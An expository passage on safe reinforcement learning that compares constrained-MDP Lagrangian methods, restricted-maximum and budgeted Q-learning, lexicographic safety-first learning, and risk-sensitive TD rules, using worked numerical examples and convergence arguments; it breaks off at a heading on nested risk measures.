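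In the larger experiment, the agent controls a tank that feeds a distillation column. It sets the outflow at each of 16 steps and should keep that outflow close to 0.8, while random inflows change the tank level. An episode fails if the level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75. Neither reward nor risk is discounted, and every episode ends, so Q-learning with a table of values would be certain to converge for a fixed weight. But the level is continuous, and the agent used neural networks, which have no such guarantee.

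Geibel and Wysotzki compared their agents with a method by Li, Wendt and colleagues (2002), which computes a fixed sequence of outflows in advance and assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. They trained two kinds of agent, one that observed the tank level and one that, like the earlier method, had to commit to a fixed sequence. The table gives the squared deviation from the desired outflow, so lower is better. The agents' results are averages over ten learning runs.

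| Method | Reacts to the tank level | At 80% reliability | At 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | no | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned policy | yes | 0.00758 | 0.02 |
| Learned fixed sequence | no | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The agent that observed the level did much better than the earlier method at both reliabilities, but it had information that the earlier method didn't use. When both methods used fixed sequences, learning was slightly better at 80% and clearly worse at 90%, so the large gain at 90% seems to come from feedback rather than from how the agent handled risk. Results also varied enough from one weight to the next that choosing the weight with the best value among all those that met the limit worked better than taking the largest permissible weight.

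A method by Neuneier and Mihatsch, which makes an agent averse to variable returns, did not help on this task. At every risk setting, the agent chose a constant outflow of 0.8. That policy has no deviation, so its returns have no variance, but with average inflows it lets the level rise from 0.4 to 0.74, just below the upper limit.

### Adjusting the price of risk automatically

Raising the weight by hand requires a new round of learning for each value. Most later work treats the task as a constrained MDP, a decision process in which the agent maximises one expected total while keeping others within limits, and adjusts the weight during learning. The tool is a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price per unit of risk. For a given price the agent maximises

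value − λ × (risk − limit)

This is the weighted sum again, with λ = 1/ξ and a constant added. After measuring the risk of its current policy, the agent changes the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + β (risk − limit))

where β is a small step size. The price rises while the policy is too dangerous and falls while there is room to spare.

The usual constrained MDP limits the average risk over starting states. If nine starting states have no risk and the tenth has a risk of 50%, the average is 5% and the policy meets a 5% limit. It would fail Geibel and Wysotzki's stopping rule, which checks each state separately.

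For any weight on risk, the best achievable score is an upper bound on the value of the best permissible policy, because that policy scores its full value plus a bonus for any unused risk. The weight ends up at the right value because its updates move towards the lowest of these bounds, which in constrained MDPs equals the true optimum under fairly general conditions. Expected reward and expected risk both depend linearly on how often the agent takes each action in each state, and those frequencies obey linear equations, so the problem is a linear programme. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* shows that, under suitable conditions, the lowest bound also equals the optimum for undiscounted totals, which include failure probabilities.

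Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes*, analysed a learning algorithm of this kind, in which a critic estimates values and an actor adjusts the policy. He relied on updates at several speeds and on the envelope theorem from economics. Under this theorem, when the weight on risk changes slightly, the best achievable score changes as if the policy had stayed the same. The agent can therefore update the weight from the measured risk alone, without working out how the policy would respond.

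The proofs rely on the two-timescale method, in which the Lagrange multiplier updates slowly. *A policy gradient approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends this to three timescales, with the critic updating fastest, the policy slower and the multiplier slowest. In practice, as *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) explains, a low step size for the multiplier lets constraint violations persist for a long time, while a high one can make the policy updates erratic.

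*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps separate reward and cost tables and claims that they converge regardless of how the multiplier changes, because neither learning target depends on it. That reasoning would not apply to Geibel and Wysotzki's update, where the weight determines the greedy action b* and so affects both targets.

Most proofs also assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have risk strictly below the limit. This bounds the optimal Lagrange multiplier, the weight placed on risk. It is at most the reward lost by switching from the optimal policy to this safer one, divided by the gap between the safer policy's risk and the limit. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier rises forever. For long-run averages, *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic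 Algorithms* (2023) also assumes that the process is ergodic under every policy, so that it keeps returning to all its states. A process that stops at a fatal crash isn't ergodic unless the crash starts a new episode.

### When two policies tie

Even under all these assumptions, the multiplier λ can converge while the policy does not. This can happen in a task with a risk limit of 0.1 and only two deterministic policies, a cautious one with value 0 and risk 0 and a bold one with value 10 and risk 0.2. Leaving out the constant term, the cautious policy scores 0 and the bold one scores 10 − 0.2λ. The bold policy scores higher when λ is below 50, the cautious one scores higher when λ is above 50, and they tie at 50.

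The best permissible solution is to toss a fair coin between the two policies, which gives a value of 5 and a risk of exactly 0.1. The optimum is worth 5 more than the cautious policy, which leaves 0.1 of the allowed risk unused, so Slater's condition bounds the penalty per unit of risk at 5 / 0.1 = 50. The bound is tight here because the penalty is also 50. At that penalty, every mixture of the two policies has the same score, so the agent can't identify the fair coin toss from the penalty alone.

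A greedy learner never finds the mixture. If the risk penalty starts at 49 with a step size of 20, the agent takes the bold policy and exceeds the limit by 0.1, which raises the penalty to 51. It then takes the cautious policy and stays 0.1 under the limit, which lowers the penalty back to 49. If the steps shrink over time, the penalty approaches 50, but the policy keeps switching between a risk of 0 and a risk of 0.2. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm avoids this switching because it considers only deterministic policies and stops raising its weight on reward when the limit is crossed. It would keep the cautious policy, which has a value of 0 instead of the mixture's 5.

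Ties of this kind are common in constrained problems. With the right penalty for violating the constraint, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. The constrained optimum is often random but is also optimal under that penalty, so the two policies must tie, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The randomness needed can be small. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that K constraints never require random choices in more than K states, provided that every deterministic policy leads to a single recurrent set of states.

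Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with three rooms. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two side rooms and as much of the rest as possible in the middle room. Choosing each available move with probability 1/2 solves the task. If the requirements are replaced by a weight on time in each side room, however, the best policy is either to return to the middle whenever possible or to stay in one side room forever. When both weights equal 1, all policies score the same. In their simulation of a standard method that updates the policy and weights together, the weight for one room passed the switching point after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy took about 8,000 more rounds to switch. This delay made the temporary violations larger.

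An agent that keeps adjusting its multipliers, the weights it places on the constraints, provably meets those constraints on average over time. Its reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The proof assumes bounded rewards, unbiased measurements and Slater's condition. The guarantee doesn't cover stopping the process and deploying the current policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore make the multipliers part of the state and keep updating them after training, so the agent keeps switching policies as it falls behind on one requirement or another. For a risk limit, this means accepting periods above the limit that are offset by periods below it.

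### Making the final policy converge

A common alternative is to store every policy from training and pick one at random for deployment. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that this takes a lot of memory and that any single policy may badly violate the constraints. In practice, people deploy the last policy, which the standard theorems don't cover. Recent work has tried to prove that this final policy converges, which is called "last-iterate" convergence.

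The augmented Lagrangian method adds a quadratic penalty to the score. In the example with the bold and cautious policies, let p be the probability of choosing the bold one. At a price of 50, the score of the mixture, including the constant, becomes

5 − (κ/2) (0.2p − 0.1)²

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ = 100, either pure policy scores 4.5 and the even mixture scores 5. The tie is gone. The agent can no longer solve the problem with ordinary Q-learning, though, because the reward for each action now depends on the policy as a whole. Lu and colleagues use policy optimisation instead and show that the final policy comes within ε of the best value and of the constraints after a number of policy-gradient evaluations that grows as 1/ε⁶. Halving the error thus multiplies the bound by 64. In a small cliff-walking task their policies converged smoothly while those of a standard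 method oscillated. On simulated robot control, with neural networks, the method performed about as well as established ones.

Another approach adds a bonus for randomness, equal to the policy's entropy multiplied by a small number τ. In the two-policy example with τ = 1, the agent chooses the bold policy with probability 0.55 when the penalty per unit of risk is 49, 0.5 when it is 50 and 0.45 when it is 51. The risk falls gradually from 0.11 to 0.09 over this range, so the penalty can settle where the risk equals the limit, and the policy settles with it. The drawback in larger problems is that the bonus also puts some probability on poor actions, and τ has to shrink along with the permitted error.

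Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, combine this bonus with a small quadratic penalty on the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on risk). Each round updates the policy once and the multiplier once. The multiplier changes so little in a round that the previous policy is already close to the new target, so one policy update is enough. After a careful start, the bound on the number of policy-gradient evaluations grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error ε multiplies it by about 11. Several earlier proofs required every state to have a positive chance of being the starting state, which is unrealistic for a robot that always leaves from the same dock, but this proof does not. It still needs Slater's condition, and its main version assumes that the agent can compute the values of each policy exactly.

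These guarantees hold for discount factors below 1 and weaken quickly as the factor γ approaches 1. In the simplest theorem in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, the step size for the Lagrange multiplier is τ(1 − γ)³ divided by the number of constraints. With one constraint, τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the step size is one ten-millionth. These theorems don't cover an undiscounted probability of failure. A result by Müller and colleagues (2024) for episodes of fixed length covers the probability of failing before a deadline, but Lu and colleagues list its bound as growing with 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error ε multiplies the bound by 1,024.

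## How can the choice of action respect a limit on risk?

Weights and multipliers trade risk against reward, so the agent still takes a dangerous action if the reward is high enough. A designer can instead restrict the agent to actions that are safe enough, regardless of reward. This replaces the maximum over actions in the Bellman operator with a more cautious rule.

### Mixing the best action with the worst

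Chris Gaskett proposed one of the simplest replacements in 2003. His pessimistic form of Q-learning values the next state at a weighted average of its highest and lowest entries:

(1 − η) max_b Q(s′, b) + η min_b Q(s′, b)

The weight η, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of pessimism. The formula also gives the value of a game in which an opponent takes control in the next state with probability η and picks the worst action there.

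Suppose a walker can take a cliff path, where the best action is worth 10 and stepping off the edge is worth −100, or an inland path, where the actions are worth 5 and 4. Under the ordinary maximum, the cliff path is worth 10 and the inland path 5, so the walker takes the cliff path. With η = 0.1, the cliff path is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1 and the inland path is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.9, so the walker goes inland.

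Because η is constant, the mix is a fixed weighted average of the maximum and the minimum, and therefore a non-expansion. The estimates then converge for any discount factor below 1, by the theorem of Littman and Szepesvári.

These values do not converge to anything a designer can compare with a risk limit. The pessimism concerns the agent's own worst action, which a competent agent would never choose, and ignores chance events that affect all actions equally. If every action on a mountain road carries the same 10% chance of a landslide, the highest and lowest entries may be equal, and the mix is then no more cautious than the ordinary maximum. The pessimism also accumulates over steps. With η = 0.1, the imaginary opponent has an 88% chance of intervening at least once in 20 steps.

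### Removing actions from the maximum

A more direct method is to take the maximum over permitted actions only. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, use the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_{b in A(s′)} Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

where A(s′) is the set of permitted actions in the next state. With a risk table and a limit δ, it contains the actions for which ρ(s′, b) ≤ δ.

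An agent that learns with the ordinary maximum and rules out dangerous actions only when it acts can get less reward than it could have reached safely. Kalweit and colleagues show this with a small example. At a fork, the upper branch leads to a reward of 3 through an unsafe state, or to a reward of 1 through a safe exit. The lower branch is safe and leads to a reward of 2. An agent that learned with the ordinary maximum values the upper branch at 3 and takes it, but then cannot enter the unsafe state and gets only 1. With the restricted maximum in the target, the upper branch is worth only 1 at the fork, so the agent takes the lower branch and gets 2.

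If the sets of permitted actions are fixed, the maximum over permitted actions is still a non-expansion. The Bellman operator therefore remains a contraction when the discount factor is below 1, and Q-learning converges to the best values achievable with those actions.

Every set of permitted actions must contain at least one action. This is harder to ensure with several constraints, because each may permit some actions while no action satisfies them all. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020), which uses the same update to imitate an expert, gives each constraint its own limit and permits only actions that meet every limit. In their driving task, Kalweit and colleagues always count driving straight on as safe and let safety override the other constraints in a conflict.

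They first tested the update on small trees with between one and ten tempting but unsafe branches. It needed 25% fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning to find the best policy when there was one such branch, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten. The comparison favours the restricted maximum because its agent knew from the start which states were unsafe, while the ordinary Q-learning agent had to learn this from penalties.

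The driving task is more informative. On a simulated motorway, the agent chose whether to keep its lane, move left or move right, and earned more reward the closer it drove to a desired speed. It had to avoid unsafe lane changes, follow the German rule of keeping right, and change lanes at most twice in ten seconds. All the agents learned from the same 500,000 recorded transitions. Over ten training runs, only the agent with the restricted maximum met every constraint at every step, and it drove fast. The agent that applied the constraints only when acting never changed lanes. Kalweit and colleagues also tried 50 settings for each of two methods that penalise violations. These agents either drove fast and committed many violations, or obeyed the rules and drove slowly.

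A planner based on a standard traffic model determined which lane changes were safe, so the agent did not have to learn the risk of a collision. It learned only one constraint from experience, the number of future lane changes.

### When the risk table settles first

If the agent learns the risk table, the sets of permitted actions change during training. Whether this prevents convergence depends on which risk the table contains.

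The minimum risk after an action doesn't depend on the reward table, because its update always assumes the safest behaviour afterwards. The risk table therefore converges under the conditions described earlier for learning without a discount. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the true risks closest to it are 0.07 and 0.12. Once every estimate stays within 0.02 of its true value, it also stays on the correct side of the limit, so the sets of permitted actions no longer change. From then on, the reward updates are ordinary Q-learning on a smaller decision process. The reward table may be badly wrong at that point, but Q-learning converges from any starting table. Both tables can use the same step sizes. The same reasoning applies to the risk of a fixed backup policy.

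The exception is an action whose true risk equals the limit. Its estimate can keep crossing the limit however small the errors become, so the action can keep entering and leaving the set over which the maximum is taken. A finite process has only finitely many risk values, so a designer who draws the limit at random from a small interval, say between 0.095 and 0.105, avoids all of them with probability one. The agent may still need many trials if an action's risk is close to the limit. If an action fails immediately with probability 0.101 and the limit is 0.1, the agent needs about 90,000 trials of that action before the standard error of the estimate is as small as the gap of 0.001.

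### When the risk table follows the policy

A designer may instead want to estimate the risk of what the agent will actually do. Kalweit and colleagues do this for lane changes. They learn one risk table for each number of steps remaining, and the target for each table uses the permitted action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The risk and reward estimates then depend on each other, because the risk estimates determine which actions are permitted and the reward estimates determine which of those the policy chooses.

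A tiny change in one risk estimate can now change the target a lot. Suppose a bold action has a Q-value of 10 and a cautious one has a Q-value of 2, with a risk limit of 0.1. If the estimated risk of the bold action falls from 0.1001 to 0.0999, the restricted maximum jumps from 2 to 10, so a change of 0.0002 in risk moves the target by 8 before discounting. The ratio between the two changes has no fixed bound, so the combined operator on the two tables is not even a non-expansion.

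This can stop learning from settling even in a small problem. Suppose a machine earns 1 each time it runs. Each run has a 0.02 probability of breaking the machine, which ends the episode. Servicing the machine earns 5 and ends the episode safely. Neither table uses a discount, every policy eventually ends the episode, and the limit on risk is 0.1.

Suppose the agent currently prefers servicing. The entries for running then describe one run followed by a service, with a value of 1 + 0.98 × 5 = 5.9 and a risk of 0.02. Running is permitted and better than servicing, so the agent switches to it. In the next exact rounds, the entries describe two runs before a service, then three, and so on. After six runs the value is 10.1, but the risk is 0.114, so the agent may no longer run. The next target is again based on servicing after the first run, so the value drops to 5.9 and the risk to 0.02, and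 the cycle repeats.

Matching the discount factors stopped the cycle in the earlier repair problem, but here they already match. Small, shrinking steps can reduce the swings until the estimated risk stays near 0.1. The policy still keeps switching, and if the designer stops training while running is permitted, the deployed agent runs the machine until it breaks. Its true risk is then 1, although the estimate in the table is about 0.1.

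Kalweit and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for constrained policy iteration, which evaluates each policy exactly before improving it, and leave further theory to future work. The first step of their proof requires the current policy's action to still be permitted after the policy is evaluated. This fails in the machine example, where the policy "always run" has a risk of 1, so the next policy is "always service", after which running looks safe again. The proof works when the limit is zero violations of fixed rules, since a policy that obeys the rules in every state stays permitted. It doesn't cover a positive limit on a quantity that changes with the policy, such as two lane changes in ten seconds.

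### How small risks add up

The minimum-risk table avoids the cycle, but the policy it permits may be just as dangerous. In the machine example, the minimum risk after running the machine is 0.02, because the agent could service it straight afterwards. This is below the limit at every step, so the agent always runs the machine. Both tables converge, but the machine is certain to break.

At every step, the agent compares risk with the limit as if it will take no more avoidable risks afterwards. If it accepts a 5% hazard at each of 20 steps, its chance of failing is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. To keep the total at 5%, the designer would have to lower the limit to about 0.26% per step. That limit would also rule out a route whose only danger is a 3% hazard, although this route meets the overall requirement.

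With a limit of zero, an agent with a correct table never fails. An action with a minimum risk of 0 leads only to states from which the agent can still avoid failure with certainty, so each of these states has another action with zero risk. With a positive limit, an allowed action can lead to a state where no action meets the limit. For example, an action might lead one time in ten to a state with a minimum risk of 0.5 and otherwise be harmless. Its minimum risk is 0.05, so an agent with a limit of 0.05 may take it and end up in that state. The designer needs a fallback for that situation, such as taking the action with the lowest risk.

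### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

The agent repeats its mistake because the state does not record how much risk it has already taken. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) add this information. They build on the budgeted MDP, which Boutilier and Lu introduced in 2016 for finite processes with known probabilities. The agent observes the state and its remaining budget β for expected future cost, then chooses an action and its budget for the next step.

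In the machine example, an agent with a budget of 0.1 uses 0.02 on the first run. If the machine survives, the budget for the rest of the episode is (0.1 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 0.082. After further successful runs it falls to 0.063, 0.044, 0.024 and 0.004. A sixth run would need 0.02, so the agent may take it only with probability 0.22. The total risk is exactly 0.1 and the expected reward is about 9.5, compared with 5 for servicing at once. No rule that always takes the same action in the same state could achieve this, because the machine is in the same state before every run.

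The agent learns a pair of values for each choice, one for reward and one for cost. The Budgeted Bellman operator adds the immediate reward and cost to the discounted pair expected in the next state. In that state, the agent considers all probability distributions over its choices with an expected cost of at most β. It takes the one with the highest expected reward, and breaks ties by choosing the lowest expected cost.

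This problem has a geometric solution. Each choice is a point on a graph, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. The agent finds the two neighboring corners on the upper edge of the points' convex hull whose costs lie on either side of the budget β. It then chooses randomly between those two choices, with probabilities that make the expected cost equal β. If the choice with the highest reward has a cost below β, the agent takes it.

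Carrara and colleagues prove that the optimal values are a fixed point of this operator, but that it is not a contraction in any problem with at least two actions. For example, suppose that in one table a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the other actions have reward 1/γ and cost ε. A second table has the same rewards, but every cost is higher by ε. With a budget of ε, the agent takes a rewarding action under the first table, but only the safe action fits the budget under the second. Applying the operator once therefore makes the tables differ by γ × 1/γ = 1, when they differed by only ε before. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the operator can magnify a difference by an arbitrarily large factor.

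The proof uses worst-case tables, and mixing usually makes the operator better behaved than the restricted maximum. For example, suppose a cautious action has reward 2 and cost 0.02, a bold one has reward 10 and cost 0.12, and the budget is 0.1. The best mixture chooses the bold action 80% of the time and has an expected reward of 8.4. If the bold action's cost rises to 0.121, the expected reward falls to about 8.34. The restricted maximum would give 2 in both cases, but would jump to 10 once the bold action's cost fell to 0.1. Mixing replaces this jump with a slope, which is steep when a little extra risk brings a lot of reward.

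The operator is a contraction again if the slope is small enough. For any two choices in a state, the reward values must differ by at most L times the difference in cost values, for some L below 1/γ − 1. An error of d in the table can shift the string by d both vertically and horizontally. The horizontal shift changes the reward at the budget by at most L × d, so the total change is at most (1 + L) × d. After discounting, the operator multiplies differences by at most γ(1 + L), which is below 1. This result was a conjecture with a sketch of a proof in the preprint, and Carrara and colleagues state it as a theorem in the published version.

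The condition is strict. With γ = 0.9, L must be below about 0.11, so an extra cost of 0.1 can add at most 0.011 of reward. Measuring reward in larger units can make a slope smaller, but the condition still fails whenever two choices have equal cost but unequal reward. For example, a driver who stays in lane can speed up or slow down at no cost, but earns more reward by going faster.

The theorem also doesn't show that the tables keep meeting the condition during learning. Carrara and colleagues start from a table of zeros, which meets it. After one exact round, the entries are the immediate rewards and costs, so two zero-cost actions with different rewards violate the condition. The theorem therefore cannot explain in general why the method converged in their experiments. They expect convergence when the optimal values are smooth and warn that learning could diverge when the slope is too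 high.

The experiments used neural networks and compared the method with agents trained under fixed Lagrange multipliers. One task was a telephone dialogue in which the system fills in a form by asking the caller either to speak, which risks recognition errors, or to use the keypad, which risks annoying the caller into hanging up. The other was driving on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic, where reward grew with speed and cost was the share of time spent in the opposite lane. In both tasks, a single budgeted model did almost as well as ten separately trained agents, and its results varied less between training runs. The designer could also change the budget after training.

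The budgeted agent kept to its limits in the dialogue task, but in the driving task its average cost was about 0.1 with a budget of 0. Carrara and colleagues suggest that the agent may have underestimated cost because of sampled transitions and errors in the network. Including the budget in the state only helps if the cost estimates are accurate, because the agent uses them to decide how much of the budget is left.

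The agent also had to explore with different budgets. In a maze with a risky, rewarding corridor and a safe, less rewarding one, an agent that explored for reward alone collected nearly all its data in the risky corridor and did badly at low budgets. Carrara and colleagues instead drew each episode's starting budget at random and kept exploratory actions within it. The resulting data covered both corridors, and the trained policy did well across the range of budgets.

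### Safety first, reward second

Every method with a limit requires the designer to choose the limit, even when nobody knows how safe the agent can be. A lexicographic order avoids this choice. The agent minimises risk first and uses reward only to choose between equally safe actions.

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed a Q-learning update for this in 1998. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues added a tolerance τ and proved convergence in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The risk table uses the usual update. The reward update takes its maximum over only the actions whose estimated risk is within τ of the lowest in that state. Further objectives can follow, each restricted to actions that are good enough on all the earlier ones.

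Without a tolerance, noise in the risk estimates would determine which of two equally safe actions the agent takes. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 0.02, but one has a Q-value of 4 and the other a Q-value of 9. If their current risk estimates are 0.0198 and 0.0203, the agent considers only the first action. A few updates later, it may consider only the second. The target for reward keeps switching between 4 and 9, no matter how accurate the risk table becomes. With a tolerance of 0.01, the agent considers both actions and takes the one with a Q-value of 9.

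The tolerance must also be small enough to exclude actions that are really worse. As printed, the theorem requires τ to be positive and smaller than the difference between the values of any two actions in any state, for every objective. This would rule out exact ties, and without ties the first objective alone determines the policy. The condition presumably applies only to nonzero differences, which fits Skalse and colleagues' discussion of tied actions in their supplement.

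With this reading, the proof resembles the argument for the minimum-risk table. The first table doesn't depend on the others, so it converges. Suppose the smallest non-zero difference in risk is 0.03 and the tolerance is 0.01. Once all errors stay below 0.005, the estimates for two equally safe actions differ by less than 0.01, and the estimated risk of any less safe action is more than 0.01 above the lowest estimate. The set then contains exactly the safest actions and never changes again. The second table therefore converges by ordinary Q-learning, and the argument repeats for the third. As usual, the proof requires either that the discount factors are below 1 or that every policy ends the episode.

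A designer can't know the smallest difference in advance. For an arbitrary tolerance τ, Skalse and colleagues show that the eventual policy falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most τ/(1 − γ) on each of the first two objectives. Small concessions at each step add up here too, so with τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.1. Without a discount, the formula gives no finite bound. The result doesn't extend to a third objective. It also doesn't guarantee that the policy settles, because an action that is exactly τ worse than the best may keep entering and leaving the set.

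Shrinking the tolerance τ to zero is a possible remedy, but if τ shrinks faster than the errors in the risk table, the agent may again exclude one of two equally safe actions. Skalse and colleagues expect a slow enough decrease to work in practice. They conjecture that a tolerance tied to how fast the estimates are changing would have a formal guarantee, but they have not proved it.

Strictly putting safety first also has a practical drawback, because reward then matters only when actions have exactly equal risk. Such ties are common when many actions carry no risk, but rare when chance can make almost any action dangerous. The agent prefers a risk of 0.0200 to one of 0.0201, whatever the difference in reward.

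This may explain one result that Skalse and colleagues report. In a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction with probability 0.1 at each step, their neural-network version of lexicographic Q-learning was the safest of the methods tested but earned no reward. Random movement makes the risk slightly different from square to square, so the agent may never have found two actions equally safe and used reward to choose between them. The same method did much better at balancing a pole on a cart that had to stay within a safe region. Among the agents that learned fairly safe policies, it earned the most reward, about as much as an agent that ignored safety.

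In the third task, driving through a busy junction, all the methods had about as many collisions as a random agent, although they still learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the lexicographic agents go on to the second objective when the first is too hard. This is worrying in an agent that is supposed to put safety first. If the estimates in the risk table don't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones, they may all lie within the tolerance, and the agent then pursues reward as if the actions were equally safe.

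## What changes when the average over outcomes becomes a risk measure?

An agent that obeys a limit on risk still averages over the random outcomes of each action. If a gamble yields 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, its mean is 8, so an ordinary Q-learning agent values it the same as a certain 8. To make the agent wary of the gamble, a designer has to replace the average over next states with a summary that gives bad outcomes more weight. Keeping a contraction after this change is fairly easy. Learning the new summary from experience is harder, because the agent sees only one next state at a time.

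### Learning the worst case

The most cautious summary is the minimum. In 1994 Matthias Heger proposed a form of Q-learning that values each action by the worst result that can follow it. An agent that moves its estimate part of the way to each new target would end up at an average, so Heger's agent keeps the lowest target it has ever seen:

Q(s, a) ← min{ Q(s, a), r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) }

Heger worked with costs and kept the highest, which only reverses the signs.

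The rule has no step size and can only lower an entry, so every entry must start at or above its correct value. An entry that starts too low stays too low. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, starting all entries at 10 is enough. No entry can then fall below its correct value, because the targets come from entries that are correct or too high. As the agent keeps trying every action, each possible bad outcome eventually occurs and lowers the entry.

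This agent ignores how likely each outcome is, so a one-in-a-million accident counts as much as a certain one. When accidents are possible everywhere, it can't tell good policies from bad ones. Geibel and Wysotzki point out in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* that all policies on their grid have the same worst outcome, since random moves can carry the agent into an error state whatever it does. Heger also proposed a milder criterion, which ignores bad outcomes whose probability is below a chosen level. An agent can't learn this criterion with the minimum rule, because the rule doesn't track how often each outcome occurs.

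### Weighting bad surprises more than good ones

In 2002 Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed a rule that lies between the average and the worst case. The agent computes the usual TD error, then multiplies it by 1 − κ if positive and by 1 + κ if negative. The risk parameter κ is between −1 and 1. At κ = 0 the rule is ordinary Q-learning, and positive values make the agent cautious.

Suppose κ is 0.5 and the agent's estimate for the gamble is 8, the true mean. A win gives an error of 2, which counts as 1. A loss gives an error of −18, which counts as −27. The average weighted error is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 27 = −1.8, so the estimate drifts down. It settles at the value m where wins and losses balance:

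0.9 × 0.5 × (10 − m) = 0.1 × 1.5 × (m + 10)

The solution is m = 5. The ordinary mean would also be 5 if the gamble lost 25% of the time, so here the rule has the same effect as raising the probability of a loss from 10% to 25%. With κ = 0.9, the effective probability of a loss is about 68% and the learned value is −3.6. As κ approaches 1, the value approaches the worst case of −10. A negative κ makes the agent risk-seeking, and κ = −0.5 gives a value of about 9.3.

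The learned value, 5, is the number at which the weighted errors average zero. Although it is not the average of the outcomes, the agent still needs only one next state for each update, because each experience gives an unbiased estimate of the average weighted error.

### Applying a utility function to the TD error

Shen and colleagues generalise the rule by passing the TD error through a utility function u:

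Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ u(TD error) − x₀ ]

The constant x₀ is an acceptance level, which is 0 in the examples here. If X is the random target, the entry settles at the number m for which the average of u(X − m) equals x₀. If u is a straight line through the origin, m is the ordinary mean. Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule uses a line with a kink at zero. A concave u, which is steeper for losses than for gains, makes the agent risk-averse. For example, u(x) = (1 − e^(−θx))/θ gives an exponential risk measure, in which a larger θ means more caution. With θ = 0.1, the gamble is worth about 5.1.

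Shen and colleagues prove that the table converges with probability one if u is strictly increasing, takes the value x₀ somewhere, and its slope always lies between two positive numbers ε and L. The discount factor must also be below 1, and the step sizes must meet the usual conditions.

The upper bound on the slope keeps a single large error from moving the estimate far past its target. The lower bound ensures that positive errors still have some effect. If u were flat for them, as it would be with κ = 1, an estimate that had fallen too low could never recover.

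The proof shows how both bounds enter. Take two tables that differ by at most d, and give both an average update with a step of 1/L. Changing the table changes the TD error, and u multiplies that change by some slope ξ between ε and L. The difference between the updated entries is then at most

(1 − ξ/L) d + (ξ/L) γ d = [1 − (1 − γ) ξ/L] d ≤ [1 − (1 − γ) ε/L] d

The first term comes from the entry itself and the second from the values of the next states. The operator is therefore a contraction, but it may be weak. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary Q-learning has a contraction factor of 0.9. Weighting surprises with κ = 0.5 gives slopes of 0.5 and 1.5 and raises the contraction factor to about 0.967. With κ = 0.9 it is about 0.995, so the guarantee weakens as the agent becomes more cautious.

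The exponential utility violates both conditions because its slope grows without limit for large losses and approaches zero for large gains. Shen and colleagues address this by relying on bounded rewards. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, then no TD error in the correct table can exceed 20 in magnitude. The designer can therefore replace u with straight lines outside that range, which leaves the solution unchanged and makes the theorem apply.

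The resulting guarantee can still be useless in practice. With θ = 1, the steepest slope in that range is e^40 times the shallowest, so the contraction factor differs from 1 by less than 10^-18. With θ = 0.1, the ratio is e^4, or about 55, and the factor is about 0.998.

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) relaxes the conditions without altering the utility function. It drops the lower bound on the slope and requires an upper bound only on each finite range, not everywhere. However, it assumes bounded rewards and proves convergence only within a region where no entry is larger than some number K. If M is the largest possible reward, then the larger of |u(M) − x₀| and |u(−M) − x₀|, divided by 1 − γ, must be less than K times the smallest slope of u between −M − K and M + K.

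The proof therefore still needs a weaker form of the lower bound on the slope, because a larger K helps only if the slope does not shrink too fast as the range widens. Ratliff and Mazumdar show that a suitable K always exists for their smoothed version of the curve from prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses. The slope of this curve falls slowly enough that K times the slope keeps growing. For the exponential utility, the slope falls so fast that K times the slope has a maximum, so they can prove convergence only for small θ. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their condition requires θ to be below about 0.035. At that level, a gamble between total returns of 10 and −10 with the usual probabilities is still worth about 7.2, so the theorem covers only mild caution. The truncation that Shen and colleagues use has no such limit on θ.

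Both papers aim to model people, not to make machines safe. Shen and colleagues had 30 volunteers play 80 rounds of an investment game, each with three linked decisions about how much money to put into a fictional stock. They fitted three models to the choices and compared them using a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Applying the utility function to the TD error improved the score by 500 points over ordinary Q-learning, compared with only 23 for applying it to the reward alone. For most volunteers, the fitted curve was risk-averse for positive errors and risk-seeking for negative ones. The rule seems to describe people well, but a safety designer would not want to copy that curve, because it makes the agent take more risks when outcomes are worse than expected.

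### Nested risk measures

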